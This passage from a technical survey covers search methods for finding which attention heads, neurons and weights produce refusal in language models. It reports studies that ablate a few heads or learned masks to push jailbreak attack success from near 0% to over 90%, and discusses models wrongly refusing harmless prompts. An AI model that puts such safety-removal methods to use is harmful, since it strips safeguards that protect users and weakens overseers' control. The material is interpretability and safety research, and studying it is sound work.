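*Submodularity In Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a short proof. Suppose the best set of $k$ components scores $v^*$ and the search has reached a score of $v$. Adding all $k$ of the best components to the current set would close the whole gap, because the score is monotone. By diminishing returns, their separate gains must add up to at least that gap. At least one of them would therefore close $1/k$ of it alone, and the search picks a component that is at least as good. After $k$ rounds the gap is at most

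$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)^k v^*,$$

which is always less than $v^*/e$. For three components it is 30% of $v^*$, so the guarantee is 70%. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can promise more than 63% for all sizes and all scores of this kind.

Similar reasoning bounds the size of the set when the researcher fixes the threshold instead. Suppose the threshold is 0.9, the smallest set that meets it has 10 components, and forward selection has reached 0.8 just before its last step. The final set then has at most $1 + 10\ln(0.9/0.1)$ components, which rounds down to 22.

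Refusal can violate both conditions. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) identified attention heads in reasoning models that suppress refusal. Ablating 3% of them cut the share of harmful outputs to below 10%, so restoring those heads must lower the refusal score.

Diminishing returns fails for an AND pair when the search restores components, and for an OR pair when it ablates them, because the whole effect comes from the second change. More generally, if restoring components has diminishing returns, ablating them has increasing returns. The guarantee can therefore cover a search for sufficient sets or a search for blocking sets in the same model, but not both, unless the components' effects are additive.

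Forward selection still has a weaker guarantee if the score is monotone and diminishing returns fails only mildly. *Guarantees for Greedy Maximization of Non-submodular Functions with Applications* (Bian, Buhmann and colleagues, 2017) states this guarantee in terms of $\gamma$, the smallest ratio of the sum of components' separate gains to their joint gain. In the worst case, forward selection reaches at least $1 - e^{-\gamma}$ of the best score, which is 63% when $\gamma = 1$, 39% when $\gamma = 0.5$, and 0% when $\gamma = 0$. In the example with four heads, the partners gain 5% each alone and 90% together, so $\gamma$ is at most 0.11 and the guarantee is at most 11%, although forward selection reached half of the best score. Forward selection often does much better than its guarantee, but a researcher cannot tell when from the search alone.

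### Ships and Sahara: forward selection of attention heads

In October 2024, Zhou and colleagues used forward selection to look for a blocking set of attention heads in Llama 2 7B chat and Vicuna 7B, two chat models built on the same pretrained model. They estimated that generating answers would take about 50 minutes per head. At that rate, choosing three heads would have taken about 15 weeks on one processor, so they used a score that was faster to compute.

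The score is called Ships, short for Safety Head ImPortant Score. For one harmful prompt, it compares the model's probabilities for the next token before and after the experimenter ablates a head:

$$\text{Ships} = \sum_t p_t \ln\frac{p_t}{q_t},$$

where $p_t$ is the probability of token $t$ in the intact model and $q_t$ is its probability after the ablation. The reasoning is that a safety-trained model refuses harmful prompts in much the same way each time, so any departure from that pattern suggests a move towards compliance.

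However, the score can also be high when the model only changes how it refuses. Suppose the intact model begins with "I" 50% of the time, "Sorry" 40% and something compliant 10%. An ablation that raises the compliant share to 40% and reduces the other two proportionally scores 0.23. An ablation that leaves the compliant share at 10% but changes "I" to 10% and "Sorry" to 80% scores 0.53, although the model is just as likely to refuse as before.

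Zhou and colleagues still raised the average attack success rate from 4% to 64% in Llama 2 and from 27% to 55% in Vicuna by ablating the head with the highest Ships score for each prompt.

Ships was also extended to find heads that matter across many prompts. This version records the activity at the top of the network for every harmful prompt and uses singular value decomposition to extract the main patterns. It then measures the angles between the patterns before and after ablating a head. A head scores highly if ablating it rotates the patterns by a large angle.

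Their search algorithm, Sahara, is forward selection with this score. In each round it tries adding each remaining head to those already chosen and keeps the one that gives the largest total angle. They usually stopped at five heads or fewer, which takes at most 5,110 tests.

They ablated heads in two ways. One evens out a head's attention across all the tokens so far, and the other shrinks the head's output almost to zero. The table shows how much the attack success rate against Llama 2 rose on the Malicious Instruct dataset, with 1.00 meaning 100 percentage points.

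| Heads chosen for | Ablation | 1 head | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole collection | attention evened out | +0.63 | +0.68 | +0.72 | +0.70 | +0.66 |
| Whole collection | output shrunk | +0.01 | +0.02 | +0.02 | +0.01 | +0.03 |
| Each prompt | attention evened out | +0.66 | +0.28 | +0.33 | +0.48 | +0.56 |
| Each prompt | output shrunk | +0.07 | +0.20 | +0.32 | +0.24 | +0.28 |

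In the first row, one head accounts for most of the effect, and the next two add only 0.05 and 0.04. Zhou and colleagues give a margin of 0.05 for their three-head result, so the figures for two to five heads are hard to tell apart. The pattern was similar on a second collection, JailbreakBench, with +0.58 for one head, a peak of +0.68 at three and +0.63 at five. In Vicuna the gains were smaller, and on Malicious Instruct they peaked at two heads.

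They attribute the decline after three heads to nonsense answers. Their scoring counted an answer as harmless if it was very short, repeated itself, or contained any of about 40 phrases. Some of these, such as "However", "illegal" and "crime", could easily appear in a harmful answer. The decline could therefore come from nonsense, changes in wording or chance. In the third row, though, the increase falls from +0.66 with one head to +0.28 with two, a drop too large to dismiss as noise. A search that stopped at the first drop would return one head in that row, while a search for the largest set that still has an effect would continue to five.

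The result also depends on the prompt format. The experiments above used bare questions or a plain question-and-answer template. With the official Llama 2 template and a short system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's request), ablation raised the attack success rate on harmful requests from zero to just over 30%. Ablating a set that removes most refusals in one format may therefore leave most of them in place in another.

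### What "safety head" can mean

Zhou and colleagues found minimal overlap between the two ablations' top ten heads. The ablation that evens out attention also picked heads more consistently across collections of prompts.

They think that safety heads extract the harmful content of a request, and that averaging over all the words hides this content. They suggest that shrinking a head's output has little effect because the model has redundant parameters, so some safety heads may wrongly appear unimportant.

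Another explanation is that a head with evened-out attention still adds a signal to the residual stream, but one it would rarely add in normal use. This unusual signal may disrupt later layers, even though they can function without the head's output. The large effect would then partly measure this disruption rather than the loss of the head's function. The second row of the table shows that the five heads Sahara found were far from being a blocking set under ablation in the ordinary sense, which removes a component's contribution.

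Zhou and colleagues also tested where these heads came from by replacing only the safety-trained model's attention weights with those of the pretrained model. The hybrid refused harmful requests nearly as well as the safety-trained model. The safety heads in Llama 2 and Vicuna also overlapped significantly, as expected if the heads formed during the pretraining the two models share.

So refusal can depend on a head that safety training did not need to change. This fits the earlier example of an AND pair in which safety training adds only the second member. It also agrees with Zong and colleagues' transplants, where MLP weights transferred far more refusal than attention weights. However, the swap doesn't show that safety training left the heads' function unchanged, because the training may have altered both attention and MLP weights, with either change enough on its own to produce refusal.

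"Safety head" could also mean a head that does little except support refusal. Ablating the heads barely lowered scores on five tests of general ability, which supports this reading. But the tests are multiple choice, so they could miss damage to the model's writing, and the model was already producing nonsense when the search removed more than three heads. The evidence best supports the more modest claim that refusal in Llama 2 is sensitive to how a few heads distribute their attention.

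### Learned masks

Greedy search commits to each choice before it has seen the next. The alternative is to give every component an adjustable mask, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies its output, and to train all the masks together while the model's weights stay fixed. The training minimizes

$$D(\text{full model},\ \text{masked model}) + \lambda \sum_i m_i,$$

where $m_i$ is the mask on component $i$. The first term keeps the masked model's predictions close to the full model's on the chosen prompts. The second is a sparsity penalty, which charges $\lambda$ for each fully open mask. A component stays only if its contribution is worth the charge.

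Masking methods were in use before they were applied to refusal. Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC with an adapted version of Subnetwork Probing, a masking method from 2021, and found ACDC somewhat better overall. A later method, Edge Pruning, masks edges, but *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* notes that this requires extra memory and changes to the model's architecture.

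A mask with fractional values must be rounded to 0s and 1s before it defines a set. If training leaves a component at 0.6, the model has learned to work with 60% of that component's output, and rounding to 1 or 0 gives a model that was never tested during training. SafeSeek, which Yu and colleagues published in March 2026, instead rounds the masks during training, using a straight-through estimator. Each forward pass uses only 0 or 1, while the backward pass ignores the rounding so that the underlying numbers can still change gradually.

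For refusal, they trained two masks together. One selects a small set that should refuse harmful requests by itself, and the other selects a large remainder that should keep the model's other abilities but not refuse. The penalty discourages overlap. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B after they removed everything outside the remainder. Their "neurons" include attention units as well as MLP units, except in the mixed runs, which treat each attention head as a single unit. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

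| Removed | Attack success | Attack success, second benchmark | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.8% | 7.9% | 69.7% |
| 3.03% of heads and 0.79% of neurons | 96.9% | 81.5% | 64.2% |
| 8.89% of heads | 60.2% | 60.0% | 59.3% |
| 0.32% of neurons | 96.1% | 96.6% | 64.2% |
| 0.20% of heads and 2.72% of neurons, without rounding in training | 21.1% | 12.5% | 57.2% |

Without rounding (last row), the search removed more than three times as many neurons, did more damage to general ability and still left most refusals in place. Accuracy on school mathematics problems was 41.9%, compared with 67.6% for the mixed set found with rounding. The backdoor run described earlier that left the model with no mathematical ability also lacked rounding.

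The result also depended on which units the search could remove. With heads alone, it removed 91 of the 1,024 heads, damaged general knowledge the most of the three runs with rounding, and reached an attack success rate of about 60%. With neurons alone, it removed 0.32% of them and did as well as the mixed search, or better on the second benchmark. The mixed set is therefore unlikely to be the smallest. Masks that switch off head outputs also needed far more heads than the one to three that Zhou and colleagues reported, though the models and the ablations both differ.

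### A blocking set and a sufficient set of different sizes

The mask for the small refusing set kept 0.32% of heads, or about three, and 1.38% of neurons. With everything else masked, the attack success rate was 0% on both benchmarks. This set cannot be the same as the removed set, although Yu and colleagues treat the two as one safety circuit. The removed set has about 31 heads, so most of them are outside the refusing set. It also has only 0.79% of neurons, so at least 0.59% of all neurons are in the refusing set but not the removed one.

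These findings are compatible because blocking and sufficient sets differ in size even for a single AND pair. The neurons in the sufficient set that were not removed still worked in the model that had stopped refusing, so they evidently could not produce refusal by themselves.

The 0% attack success rate is weaker evidence of sufficiency than it appears. It comes from a judge model, and a model with about 1% of its heads and neurons might well write gibberish or refuse every request, either of which could also score 0%. The training did push the set towards refusals, but showing that the set is sufficient for refusal would require its refusal rates on both harmful and harmless prompts. The corresponding set for Qwen3 8B was larger, with 0.87% of heads and 9.10% of neurons, and its attack success rates of 2.3% and 7.8% were slightly higher than the full model's.

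### What a learned mask gains and loses

The main advantage of learned masks is that they can capture joint effects. For an AND pair in which the behaviour's strength is $m_a m_b$, the benefit of opening one mask is proportional to how open the other is. If both start near 1, closing either would weaken the behaviour, so training keeps both, as backward elimination would. Training also adjusts the masks for all components at once. Yu and colleagues report about 30 minutes for a full optimization, while even a single pass of ablations over the heads of a similar model takes hundreds of hours if each test requires the model to write answers.

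But the result can depend on the starting point. Suppose the loss for the same AND pair is $1 - m_a m_b + \lambda(m_a + m_b)$ with $\lambda = 0.2$. The loss is 0.4 if both are kept and 1 if both are dropped, so keeping both is best. If both masks start at 0.1, however, slightly increasing either one lowers the $1 - m_a m_b$ term by only half as much as it raises the penalty. Both masks therefore shrink to zero, and the search misses the pair.

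For an OR pair, the starting values determine which member the mask keeps. The loss is then $(1 - m_a)(1 - m_b) + \lambda(m_a + m_b)$. With $\lambda = 0.2$ and starting values of $m_a = 0.90$ and $m_b = 0.91$, training at first lowers both, but it lowers $m_a$ slightly faster because the higher value of $m_b$ makes $a$ less necessary. The difference grows until $m_b$ reaches 1 and $m_a$ reaches 0. Swapping the starting values would keep $a$ instead, so $b$ is no more responsible for the behaviour than $a$.

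The penalty has just as much influence. Yu and colleagues set it separately for each kind of unit, and in the mixed search for refusal they made it six times as large for a head as for a neuron. The proportion of heads to neurons in the result therefore partly reflects that choice. The method also does not guarantee even local minimality, because training can stop before each remaining component has been tested for removal individually. A backward elimination pass over the final set could remove some of them, using one test per component.

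A learned mask may also create the behaviour it is supposed to find, because choosing which of hundreds of thousands of components to switch off is itself a form of training. Conmy and colleagues tested for this by running their methods on networks whose weights they had reset, which should contain no circuit for the task. Subnetwork Probing still found subnetworks that partly imitated the behaviour, especially when it replaced the removed components' activity with zeros. SafeSeek also multiplies removed components by zero, and in its experiments it learned masks from only 100 examples. Running the same search on a model without safety training would show how much refusal a mask can produce without that training.

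## Delta debugging: narrowing a set by halves

Greedy search adds or removes one component at a time, so it needs at least one test per component. Delta debugging starts by removing large groups and moves to smaller ones only when that fails. If refusal depends on a few attention heads out of a thousand, delta debugging may find them in a few dozen tests.

Andreas Zeller and Ralf Hildebrandt developed delta debugging to shorten inputs that crash a program. Most of a long input usually has nothing to do with the crash, and finding the relevant part by hand is slow. *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* (Zeller, 2001) describes an 896-line web page that crashed the Mozilla browser when a user printed it. The algorithm, called ddmin, cut the page to one line in 57 automatic tests. A second run, on the characters of that line, left only the tag for a selection list.

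### The ddmin algorithm

The search starts with a set that works, meaning that it produces the behaviour, and with the number of parts $n$ set to 2.

1. Split the current set into $n$ parts of about equal size.
2. Test each part by itself. If one works, make it the current set, reset $n$ to 2 and go back to step 1.
3. Otherwise, test each complement, which is the current set without one of the parts. If one works, make it the current set, lower $n$ by one (but not below 2) and go back to step 1.
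4. If no part or complement works, double $n$, up to the number of components left, and go back to step 1.
5. Stop when every part is a single component and no complement works.

Step 3 lowers $n$ by only one so that the remaining parts keep their size. If $n$ went back to 2, the search would have to subdivide the set again to reach parts that small.

When the search stops, it has tested removing each remaining component on its own, and each removal broke the behaviour. The result is therefore 1-minimal, even if the test is not monotone, as long as the test always gives the same result for the same set. Removing two components together might still preserve the behaviour, as with repeated backward elimination.

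Suppose there are eight components, and a set works only if it contains both 2 and 4:

| Current set | Parts | Sets tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | 2 | {1, 2, 3, 4} | works |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2 | {1, 2} and {3, 4} | neither works |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 | {1}, {2}, {3} and {4} | none works |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 | {2, 3, 4} | works |
| 2, 3, 4 | 3 | {2, 4} | works |

The search stores its results, so it doesn't repeat tests such as {3, 4} in the last row. It then stops because earlier results show that neither {2} nor {4} works alone. This takes nine tests, while a single pass of backward elimination takes eight and gives the same answer.

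ddmin saves tests on larger sets. If only heads 2 and 4 out of 1,024 are needed, ddmin halves the set eight times and finishes after 16 tests, while the single pass takes 1,024. If the first and last heads are needed instead, neither half works alone, so ddmin has to remove a quarter at a time and takes 65 tests in total.

### Best and worst cases

In Zeller's best case, the behaviour needs only one component, and every set containing that component produces the behaviour. Delta debugging is then a binary search and takes at most $2\log_2 n$ tests for $n$ components, or 20 for 1,024 heads.

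The worst case has two stages. At first nothing works until every part is a single component, which takes about $4n$ tests. From then on, the only complement that works is always the last one tested, so the search removes one component per round and makes $n^2 - n$ further tests. The total is

$$4n + (n^2 - n) = n^2 + 3n,$$

or 1,051,648 for 1,024 heads. About half of these tests repeat earlier ones on single components. A search that stores its results therefore needs roughly as many as the 524,800 of repeated backward elimination.

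Real inputs needed far fewer tests than the formula's maximum. For a 755-character C program that crashed a compiler, the maximum is about 572,000 tests, but Zeller's implementation cut the program to 77 characters in 733. The first two tests removed three quarters of the program. Progress was slower over the other 731 because deleting arbitrary characters usually leaves invalid code.

The search takes much longer if the minimal set is large. In another experiment, a million random characters crashed a Unix tool. After 494 tests only 2,122 characters were left, but removing one more took over another 10,000 tests. Confirming that a set is 1-minimal requires at least one test per member, which means at least three tests for a set of three heads and 20,000 for the neurons that Chen and colleagues patched.

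Scattered sets also require many tests. If refusal needed every second head out of 1,024, any group of two or more adjacent heads would contain a needed one, so ddmin would run more than 3,000 tests before it removed anything.

### From crashing programs to refusing models

No published study appears to apply delta debugging to the heads, neurons or weights of a language model. Adapting the method to these components is simple and can be done in either direction. A later section runs ddmin on published refusal counts.

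To shrink a sufficient set, the search starts with all the components and keeps a smaller set $S$ if $v(S) \ge \tau$. To shrink a blocking set, it starts with a group of ablations that together stop refusal and keeps a smaller group if the refusal rate stays below $\tau$. In the resulting group, restoring any one component brings the rate back to at least $\tau$.

In his compiler example, Zeller used ddmin to search for options sufficient to stop a crash. Switching on all 31 optimization options stopped it, and in seven tests ddmin found one that was sufficient alone. After Zeller excluded that option, another seven tests found a second. The remaining 29 did not stop the crash. The two options form an OR pair, but a single run returned only one of them. A researcher who finds a sufficient set for refusal could likewise exclude its members and search the rest for another.

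The first tests in a search from the full model would ablate half of it, which may leave a model that writes only nonsense. Zeller allows for a third outcome, "unresolved", when a test neither reproduces the failure nor passes normally. ddmin treats an unresolved set as one that does not work. Many unresolved tests push the search towards its worst case, because it has to divide the set finely before it can remove anything. Nonsense is a bigger problem in a search for a blocking set, because it can be mistaken for a loss of refusal unless the test also measures general ability.

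Transplantation should reduce this problem, because a hybrid of two working models is more likely to produce normal text than a half-ablated model. It is also closer to Zeller's original formulation, in which the elements are the changes between a working run and a failing one.

There is some evidence that a small fraction of the weight changes from fine-tuning can produce a behaviour. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) selects among these changes using a learned ranking rather than delta debugging. Applying less than 1% of them was enough to recover the behaviour the training aimed at, but reproducing the training's side effects usually required a larger share.

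The definition of the test strongly affects the size of the result. When Zeller counted any crash as a success, ddmin cut one input for a text formatter to 3 characters. When he required the crash to occur at the same place in the program as the original, ddmin left 393 characters. The shorter input had apparently triggered a different fault. Similarly, a refusal search that tested only harmful prompts could end with a set of parameters that makes the model refuse everything. Including harmless prompts that the model should answer would rule that out, but the set would probably be larger.

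### The cost of the four methods

The table compares the four methods on 1,024 heads. One test means running all the prompts once and scoring the answers. The times assume the earlier estimate of 50 minutes per test for Llama 2 7B.

| Method | Tests | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrum scores | 1, with the model unaltered | 50 minutes | ranking by association |
| Patching each head separately | 1,024 | 5 weeks | ranking by separate effects |
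| Greedy: forward selection of 3 heads | 3,069 | 15 weeks | set of a chosen size |
| Greedy: backward elimination, one pass | 1,024 | 5 weeks | working set, 1-minimal if the test is monotone |
| ddmin, one head needed | up to 20 | 17 hours | 1-minimal set |
| ddmin, first and last heads needed | 65 | 54 hours | 1-minimal set |
| ddmin, worst case | 1,051,648 | 100 years | 1-minimal set |

The times assume one processor. Patching is easy to spread over many processors because no test depends on another's result. ddmin can run the tests within a round in parallel, but it must finish the round before choosing the next sets.

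A researcher could also combine the methods and sort the heads by their patching or spectrum scores before running ddmin. ddmin splits the set by position, so it finishes sooner when the needed components are close together, as the difference between 16 and 65 tests shows. If the scores are reasonably accurate, most of the needed heads will be near the front, and ddmin can discard the unneeded ones in large groups. A bad ranking would make the search slower, but the result would still be 1-minimal.

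Another way to save tests is to start with coarse units. Zeller minimized the Mozilla page by lines, then by characters. A model search could remove blocks of layers first, then heads within the remaining blocks. However, this guarantees 1-minimality only for the units of the last stage, and the search never restores a block it removed earlier.

### DD-CAM: internal units of image classifiers

*DD-CAM* (Khadka, Kacker and colleagues, 2026) applies delta debugging to the internal units of image classifiers. It is the closest published work to a component search in a language model. The units come from just before the final stage of the network. In convolutional networks they are feature maps, grids that record where a pattern occurs in the image. In vision transformers they are patch tokens, which each represent a small square of the image. A set of units works if the classifier still gives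 the same top answer when all the other units are set to zero.

Each test takes little compute because the researchers store the units' values and rerun only the last part of the network. A search over attention heads would usually have to rerun most of the model and generate new answers.

Khadka and colleagues' version of ddmin tests only complements and goes back to splitting the set into two parts after every removal. On the eight-component example, it also takes nine different tests. For classifiers whose final stage just adds up the units' contributions, they use the faster single pass of backward elimination described earlier.

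They state that the single pass also guarantees 1-minimality, but it doesn't if some units reduce the top answer's lead over the runner-up. Suppose three units contribute +2, +2 and −3 to that lead, for a total of +1. Removing either of the first two would make the lead −1, so the pass keeps both. It then removes the third, which raises the lead to 4. Either of the first two is now unnecessary, because the other gives a lead of 2 by itself, but the pass has already tested them. The contributions in this example are additive, so the absence of interaction doesn't guarantee 1-minimality without monotonicity.

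Khadka and colleagues used the selected units to draw heat maps of the image regions behind each decision. They compared these with maps from seven other methods on 2,000 photographs and eight classifiers. Their method, DD-CAM, came first in 15 of 18 comparisons, which covered six quality measures for each of three groups of classifiers. One measure is how much confidence the classifier loses when given the heat map instead of the original image. For vision transformers the average loss was 0.083, compared with 0.138 for the next best method. The lead was much smaller for the two groups of convolutional networks, at 0.139 against 0.151 and 0.161 against 0.168. DD-CAM took 1.5 to 1.9 seconds per image, while most gradient methods took less than a tenth of a second.

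The DD-CAM evaluation also used 1,000 chest X-rays on which radiologists had drawn boxes around signs of disease. The overlap between DD-CAM's heat maps and the boxes, measured as the shared area divided by the combined area, averaged 0.263, compared with 0.181 for the best alternative. DD-CAM's maps covered 69% of the boxed area on average, but only 31% of what they highlighted was inside a box.

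These results suggest that discarding unnecessary units gives a clearer picture of what a classifier responds to. They are weaker evidence about the search, because the measures score the heat maps and not the size of the sets. The method also draws only one map per image, although a different 1-minimal set for the same image might produce a different map.

### DDOR: the words that trigger a refusal

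Researchers have used delta debugging to study refusal in language models, but they applied it to the prompt rather than the model. *DDOR* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searches for the smallest part of a prompt that a model still refuses. It removes whole sentences first, then single words once only one sentence is left. It reduced "How do I kill a python process running in the background?" to the word "kill". When the researchers changed "kill" to "terminate" in the full question, the model answered it.

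In experiments on six models, the search took an average of 10.57 tests per prompt on XSTest and 17.66 on OR-Bench, two collections of harmless requests that models often refuse. Their prompts average 8.45 and 18.43 words, so removing each word once and testing the result would have taken about as many tests. Halving saves few tests when the set is this small, as in the eight-component example.

The study also shows the difference between a sufficient set and a blocking set. The fragment that the search finds is sufficient, because the model refuses it with every other word removed. It is also a blocking set if rewording it stops the model from refusing the full prompt. On XSTest, rewording only the fragment fixed an average of 86% of the wrongly refused prompts. On OR-Bench it fixed only 52%, and rewriting the whole prompt fixed more in all six models. Many of the longer prompts probably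 contain several phrases that are each enough to cause a refusal, so the model still refuses after one is changed. Some of the replacement words may also have triggered refusals.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues caution that a fragment may trigger refusal by a different mechanism from the full prompt. Some of the fragments are barely language, such as "veil the truth?", and a model might refuse them because they lack the context that made the request harmless. Similarly, when a search over components finds a small set that produces refusal in isolation, that set may not do so by the same mechanism as the full model.

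### Using earlier tests to skip later ones

Several variants of ddmin run fewer tests by learning from earlier results. One of them, ProbDD, estimates the probability that each element is needed. It then tries to delete the group with the largest expected gain, which is the group's size multiplied by the probability that it contains no needed element.

Suppose each of 1,024 heads has a 1% chance of being needed, independently of the others. The best first attempt is to delete about 100 of them. The chance that all 100 are unnecessary is $0.99^{100}$, or 37%, so the attempt removes 37 heads on average. If it fails and the test is monotone, at least one of the 100 is needed, and the estimated chance that any given one of them is needed rises from 1% to 1.6%. In a refusal search, the starting probabilities could come from patching or spectrum scores.

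Tao and Xue (2025), in *Accelerating Delta Debugging through Probabilistic Monotonicity Assessment*, list three assumptions behind delta debugging: monotonicity, unambiguity (if two sets work, so does the set of elements they share) and consistency (every test gives a clear yes or no).

An OR pair violates unambiguity because each member works alone but the two do not overlap. If all three assumptions hold, there is exactly one smallest working set.

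Under monotonicity, a search never needs to test a subset of a set that has already failed. But skipping all such tests can miss reductions if the assumption is wrong. Tao and Xue therefore estimate how far to trust it during the search. They keep a running score $M$, which starts at 0. Whenever a smaller set works, they check whether any larger set containing it has failed. If none has, $M$ rises by 1, and if one has, $M$ falls by 1. Their confidence in monotonicity is

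$$C = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-M}},$$

and the search skips each test that monotonicity makes unnecessary with probability $C$. That probability is 0.5 at the start, 0.73 after one success that fits the assumption and 0.98 after four.

Adding the method to Chisel, an existing tool that uses ddmin, cut the number of tests by an average of 80.5% and the running time by 59.2% on 30 C programs. The final programs were 6.7% smaller on average, but all of that gain came from six programs for which both versions of Chisel ran out of time. On the other 24, the results were mostly identical in size.

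In three cases the new method left a program that was 0.9% to 2.7% larger. Tao and Xue traced one of these to four skipped tests that would have succeeded. In three of the four, a larger program did not show the bug because extra statements prevented the compiler from making a faulty optimization. Removing those statements exposed the bug. A head that suppresses refusal could have the same effect on a component search.

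The confidence score is also likely to be too high. A success can count against monotonicity only if a larger set has already failed, and the method tends to skip tests where this is the case. At a confidence of 0.98, it runs only 2% of them. A success with no failed larger set on record always raises the score, although it could not have revealed a violation. Someone searching for refusal components could correct for this by running a fixed share of the skippable tests and estimating the violation rate from those alone.

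ProbDD took longer than Tao and Xue's method on these programs but needed slightly fewer tests, averaging 2,688 against 2,875. Chisel alone needed 13,612. The number of tests matters more for a language model, because each test can take minutes and choosing the next set takes negligible time by comparison.

### Noisy tests

All these methods assume that a set either works or does not. But whether the refusal rate crosses the threshold can depend on the sample of prompts and on chance, since models often generate text partly at random.

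Suppose the threshold is 90% and each test uses 100 fresh prompts. A set with a true refusal rate of 93% will fail about 9% of the time, and a set with a true rate of 85% will pass about 10% of the time. When a set whose true rate is above the threshold fails, the search keeps components it could have removed. It may still remove them later, at a finer division, so the main effect is often extra tests. When a set whose true rate is below the threshold passes, the search discards components needed for refusal, and ddmin never restores them.

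A long search is likely to make the second error at least once. If it tests 20 sets that each have a true rate of 85%, the chance that at least one passes is 88%. The search then continues from a set whose true rate is below the threshold, and another lucky result can lead it to a set with an even lower rate. The final set will have passed its test, so its recorded score won't reveal the error.

Making the model deterministic solves only part of this. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues had the models always output the most probable next token during the search, and their refusal judge matched human labels on 394 of 400 answers. But they searched for the trigger in one prompt at a time, whereas a component search uses a refusal rate over many prompts. If it reuses the same 100 prompts throughout, its results are repeatable, but it will favour sets that happen to do well on those prompts, so the final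 set needs to be tested on new ones.

Using 400 prompts instead of 100 would reduce the chance that a set with a true rate of 85% passes to well under 1%. Since only a passing result leads to permanent removals, a search could test each set on 100 prompts and run the other 300 only if the set passes. Most tests in a typical search fail, so this would take far less compute than using 400 prompts every time.

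*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) addresses the same problem in simulated lifts and robots, where a test can fail on one run and pass on the next. The basic method runs every candidate several times and compares the failures statistically with the original ones. Because this takes too long in slow simulations, a faster version accepts reductions provisionally, stores the earlier versions and returns to one if a later check fails. The same design would let a refusal search recover components it had discarded by mistake.

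Valle and colleagues found that the shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals, because shortening had removed events that added randomness. Shrinking a set of model components may not have this effect, since ablation can also make a model's behaviour more erratic. Repeated runs do not restore ddmin's guarantee for a fixed test. The search might keep a component only because its removal failed by chance, so they do not claim their results are 1-minimal.

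## Interaction and non-monotonicity: several searches of one table

When there are only a few components, a researcher can score every subset and check what each search method would return. Zong and colleagues published such scores for four neighbouring layers. The methods from the last four sections disagree on these scores about which layer matters most and which set is minimal, because a subset's score is not simply the sum of its layers' individual scores. This may reflect real interaction between the layers, or only chance variation in small samples.

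### Interaction terms and Shapley values

The pairwise interaction compares the joint effect of two components with the sum of their separate effects:

$$I(i,j) = v(\{i,j\}) - v(\{i\}) - v(\{j\}) + v(\varnothing)$$

The two middle terms each subtract the baseline, so the last term adds it back once. If the score is 1 when the model refuses and 0 when it does not, an AND pair has an interaction of $1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 1$ and an OR pair has $1 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -1$.

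The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, gives each component a share of the total score. It is the component's average gain over every order in which the $n$ components could join the set:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Shapley values divide $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$ among the components. Each member of a pair gets 1/2 whether the pair is AND or OR, so the values don't show whether components depend on each other or can replace each other.

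Interaction also depends on the scale of the score. Suppose the log-odds of refusal start at −6 and each of eight blocks of layers adds exactly 1. One block raises the chance of refusal to 0.7%, while all eight raise it to 88%. The blocks therefore interact strongly in refusal counts even though their effects on the log-odds simply add. A fall in the score is harder to attribute to the choice of scale, because adding a component that makes refusal of a prompt less likely also lowers the log-odds.

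### Copying safety-trained weights into a model without them

Zong and colleagues transplanted weights within two pairs of models. One pair is RealSafe-R1-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with 28 layers each. The other is saferlhf_ultra_sft, a safety-trained model with 32 layers, and the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B. They took up to 30 harmful prompts from each of three benchmarks, keeping only those that the safety-trained model refused and its partner answered. They later built a set of 100 such prompts for the RealSafe pair. They read all the answers themselves and counted only explicit refusals.

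The last column of the table shows the interaction between MLP and attention weights, assuming the remaining weights make no difference. The safety-trained model refuses every prompt and its partner refuses none, because the researchers selected the prompts that way.

| Pair and prompts | MLP weights copied | Attention weights copied | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealSafe, TwinPrompt (30) | 19 | 5 | +6 |
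| RealSafe, SGXSTest (30) | 17 | 2 | +11 |
| RealSafe, AdvBench (30) | 27 | 10 | −7 |
| RealSafe, larger set (100) | 61 | 8 | +31 |
| Llama, TwinPrompt (30) | 21 | 5 | +4 |
| Llama, SGXSTest (30) | 4 | 0 | +26 |
| Llama, AdvBench (30) | 17 | 0 | +13 |

Copying the MLP weights transferred more refusal than copying the attention weights in every row. On the larger set the gap is 53 refusals, with a standard error of about 6, so chance cannot explain it. But the MLP weights make up about 70% of a Llama model of this size, so copying them replaces far more of the model.

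The last column also limits the claim that MLP weights carry refusal. In the Llama pair, they transferred only 4 of 30 refusals on SGXSTest, and attention weights transferred none. The other 26 needed both kinds of weights, or some that neither transplant included. The transplants in this pair also carried over instruction-following training along with safety training, because saferlhf_ultra_sft started from the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B and the transplants went into the pretrained version.

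*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* reports a similar division of labour without moving any weights. It covers 18 pairs of pretrained and instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. The researchers read the residual stream before and after each attention or MLP step as if it were the model's final output. They measured how far the step shifted the balance from complying tokens towards refusing ones, and how much larger that shift was on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. MLP steps contributed more to refusal than attention steps in all 18 instruction-tuned models.

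Some steps pushed against refusal. In the MLP layers of the tuned models, the total push against refusal was 0.32 times the push towards it. In the attention layers it was 1.20 times, so their net effect was against refusal. Components that push against refusal could make it non-monotone.

The two studies point to different depths. In the 18 tuned models, the last quarter of the network supplied a median of 64% of the MLP push towards refusal, but Zong and colleagues found the strongest single block in layers 8 to 11. Both may be right, because a middle layer could compute something that late layers turn into the words of a refusal. The middle layer would then stand out in a transplant, and the late layers would stand out in a reading of the residual stream.

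### Whether extra blocks lower refusal

Zong and colleagues then divided the MLP weights into blocks of four layers and added them by forward selection. The table gives the number of refusals after each addition.

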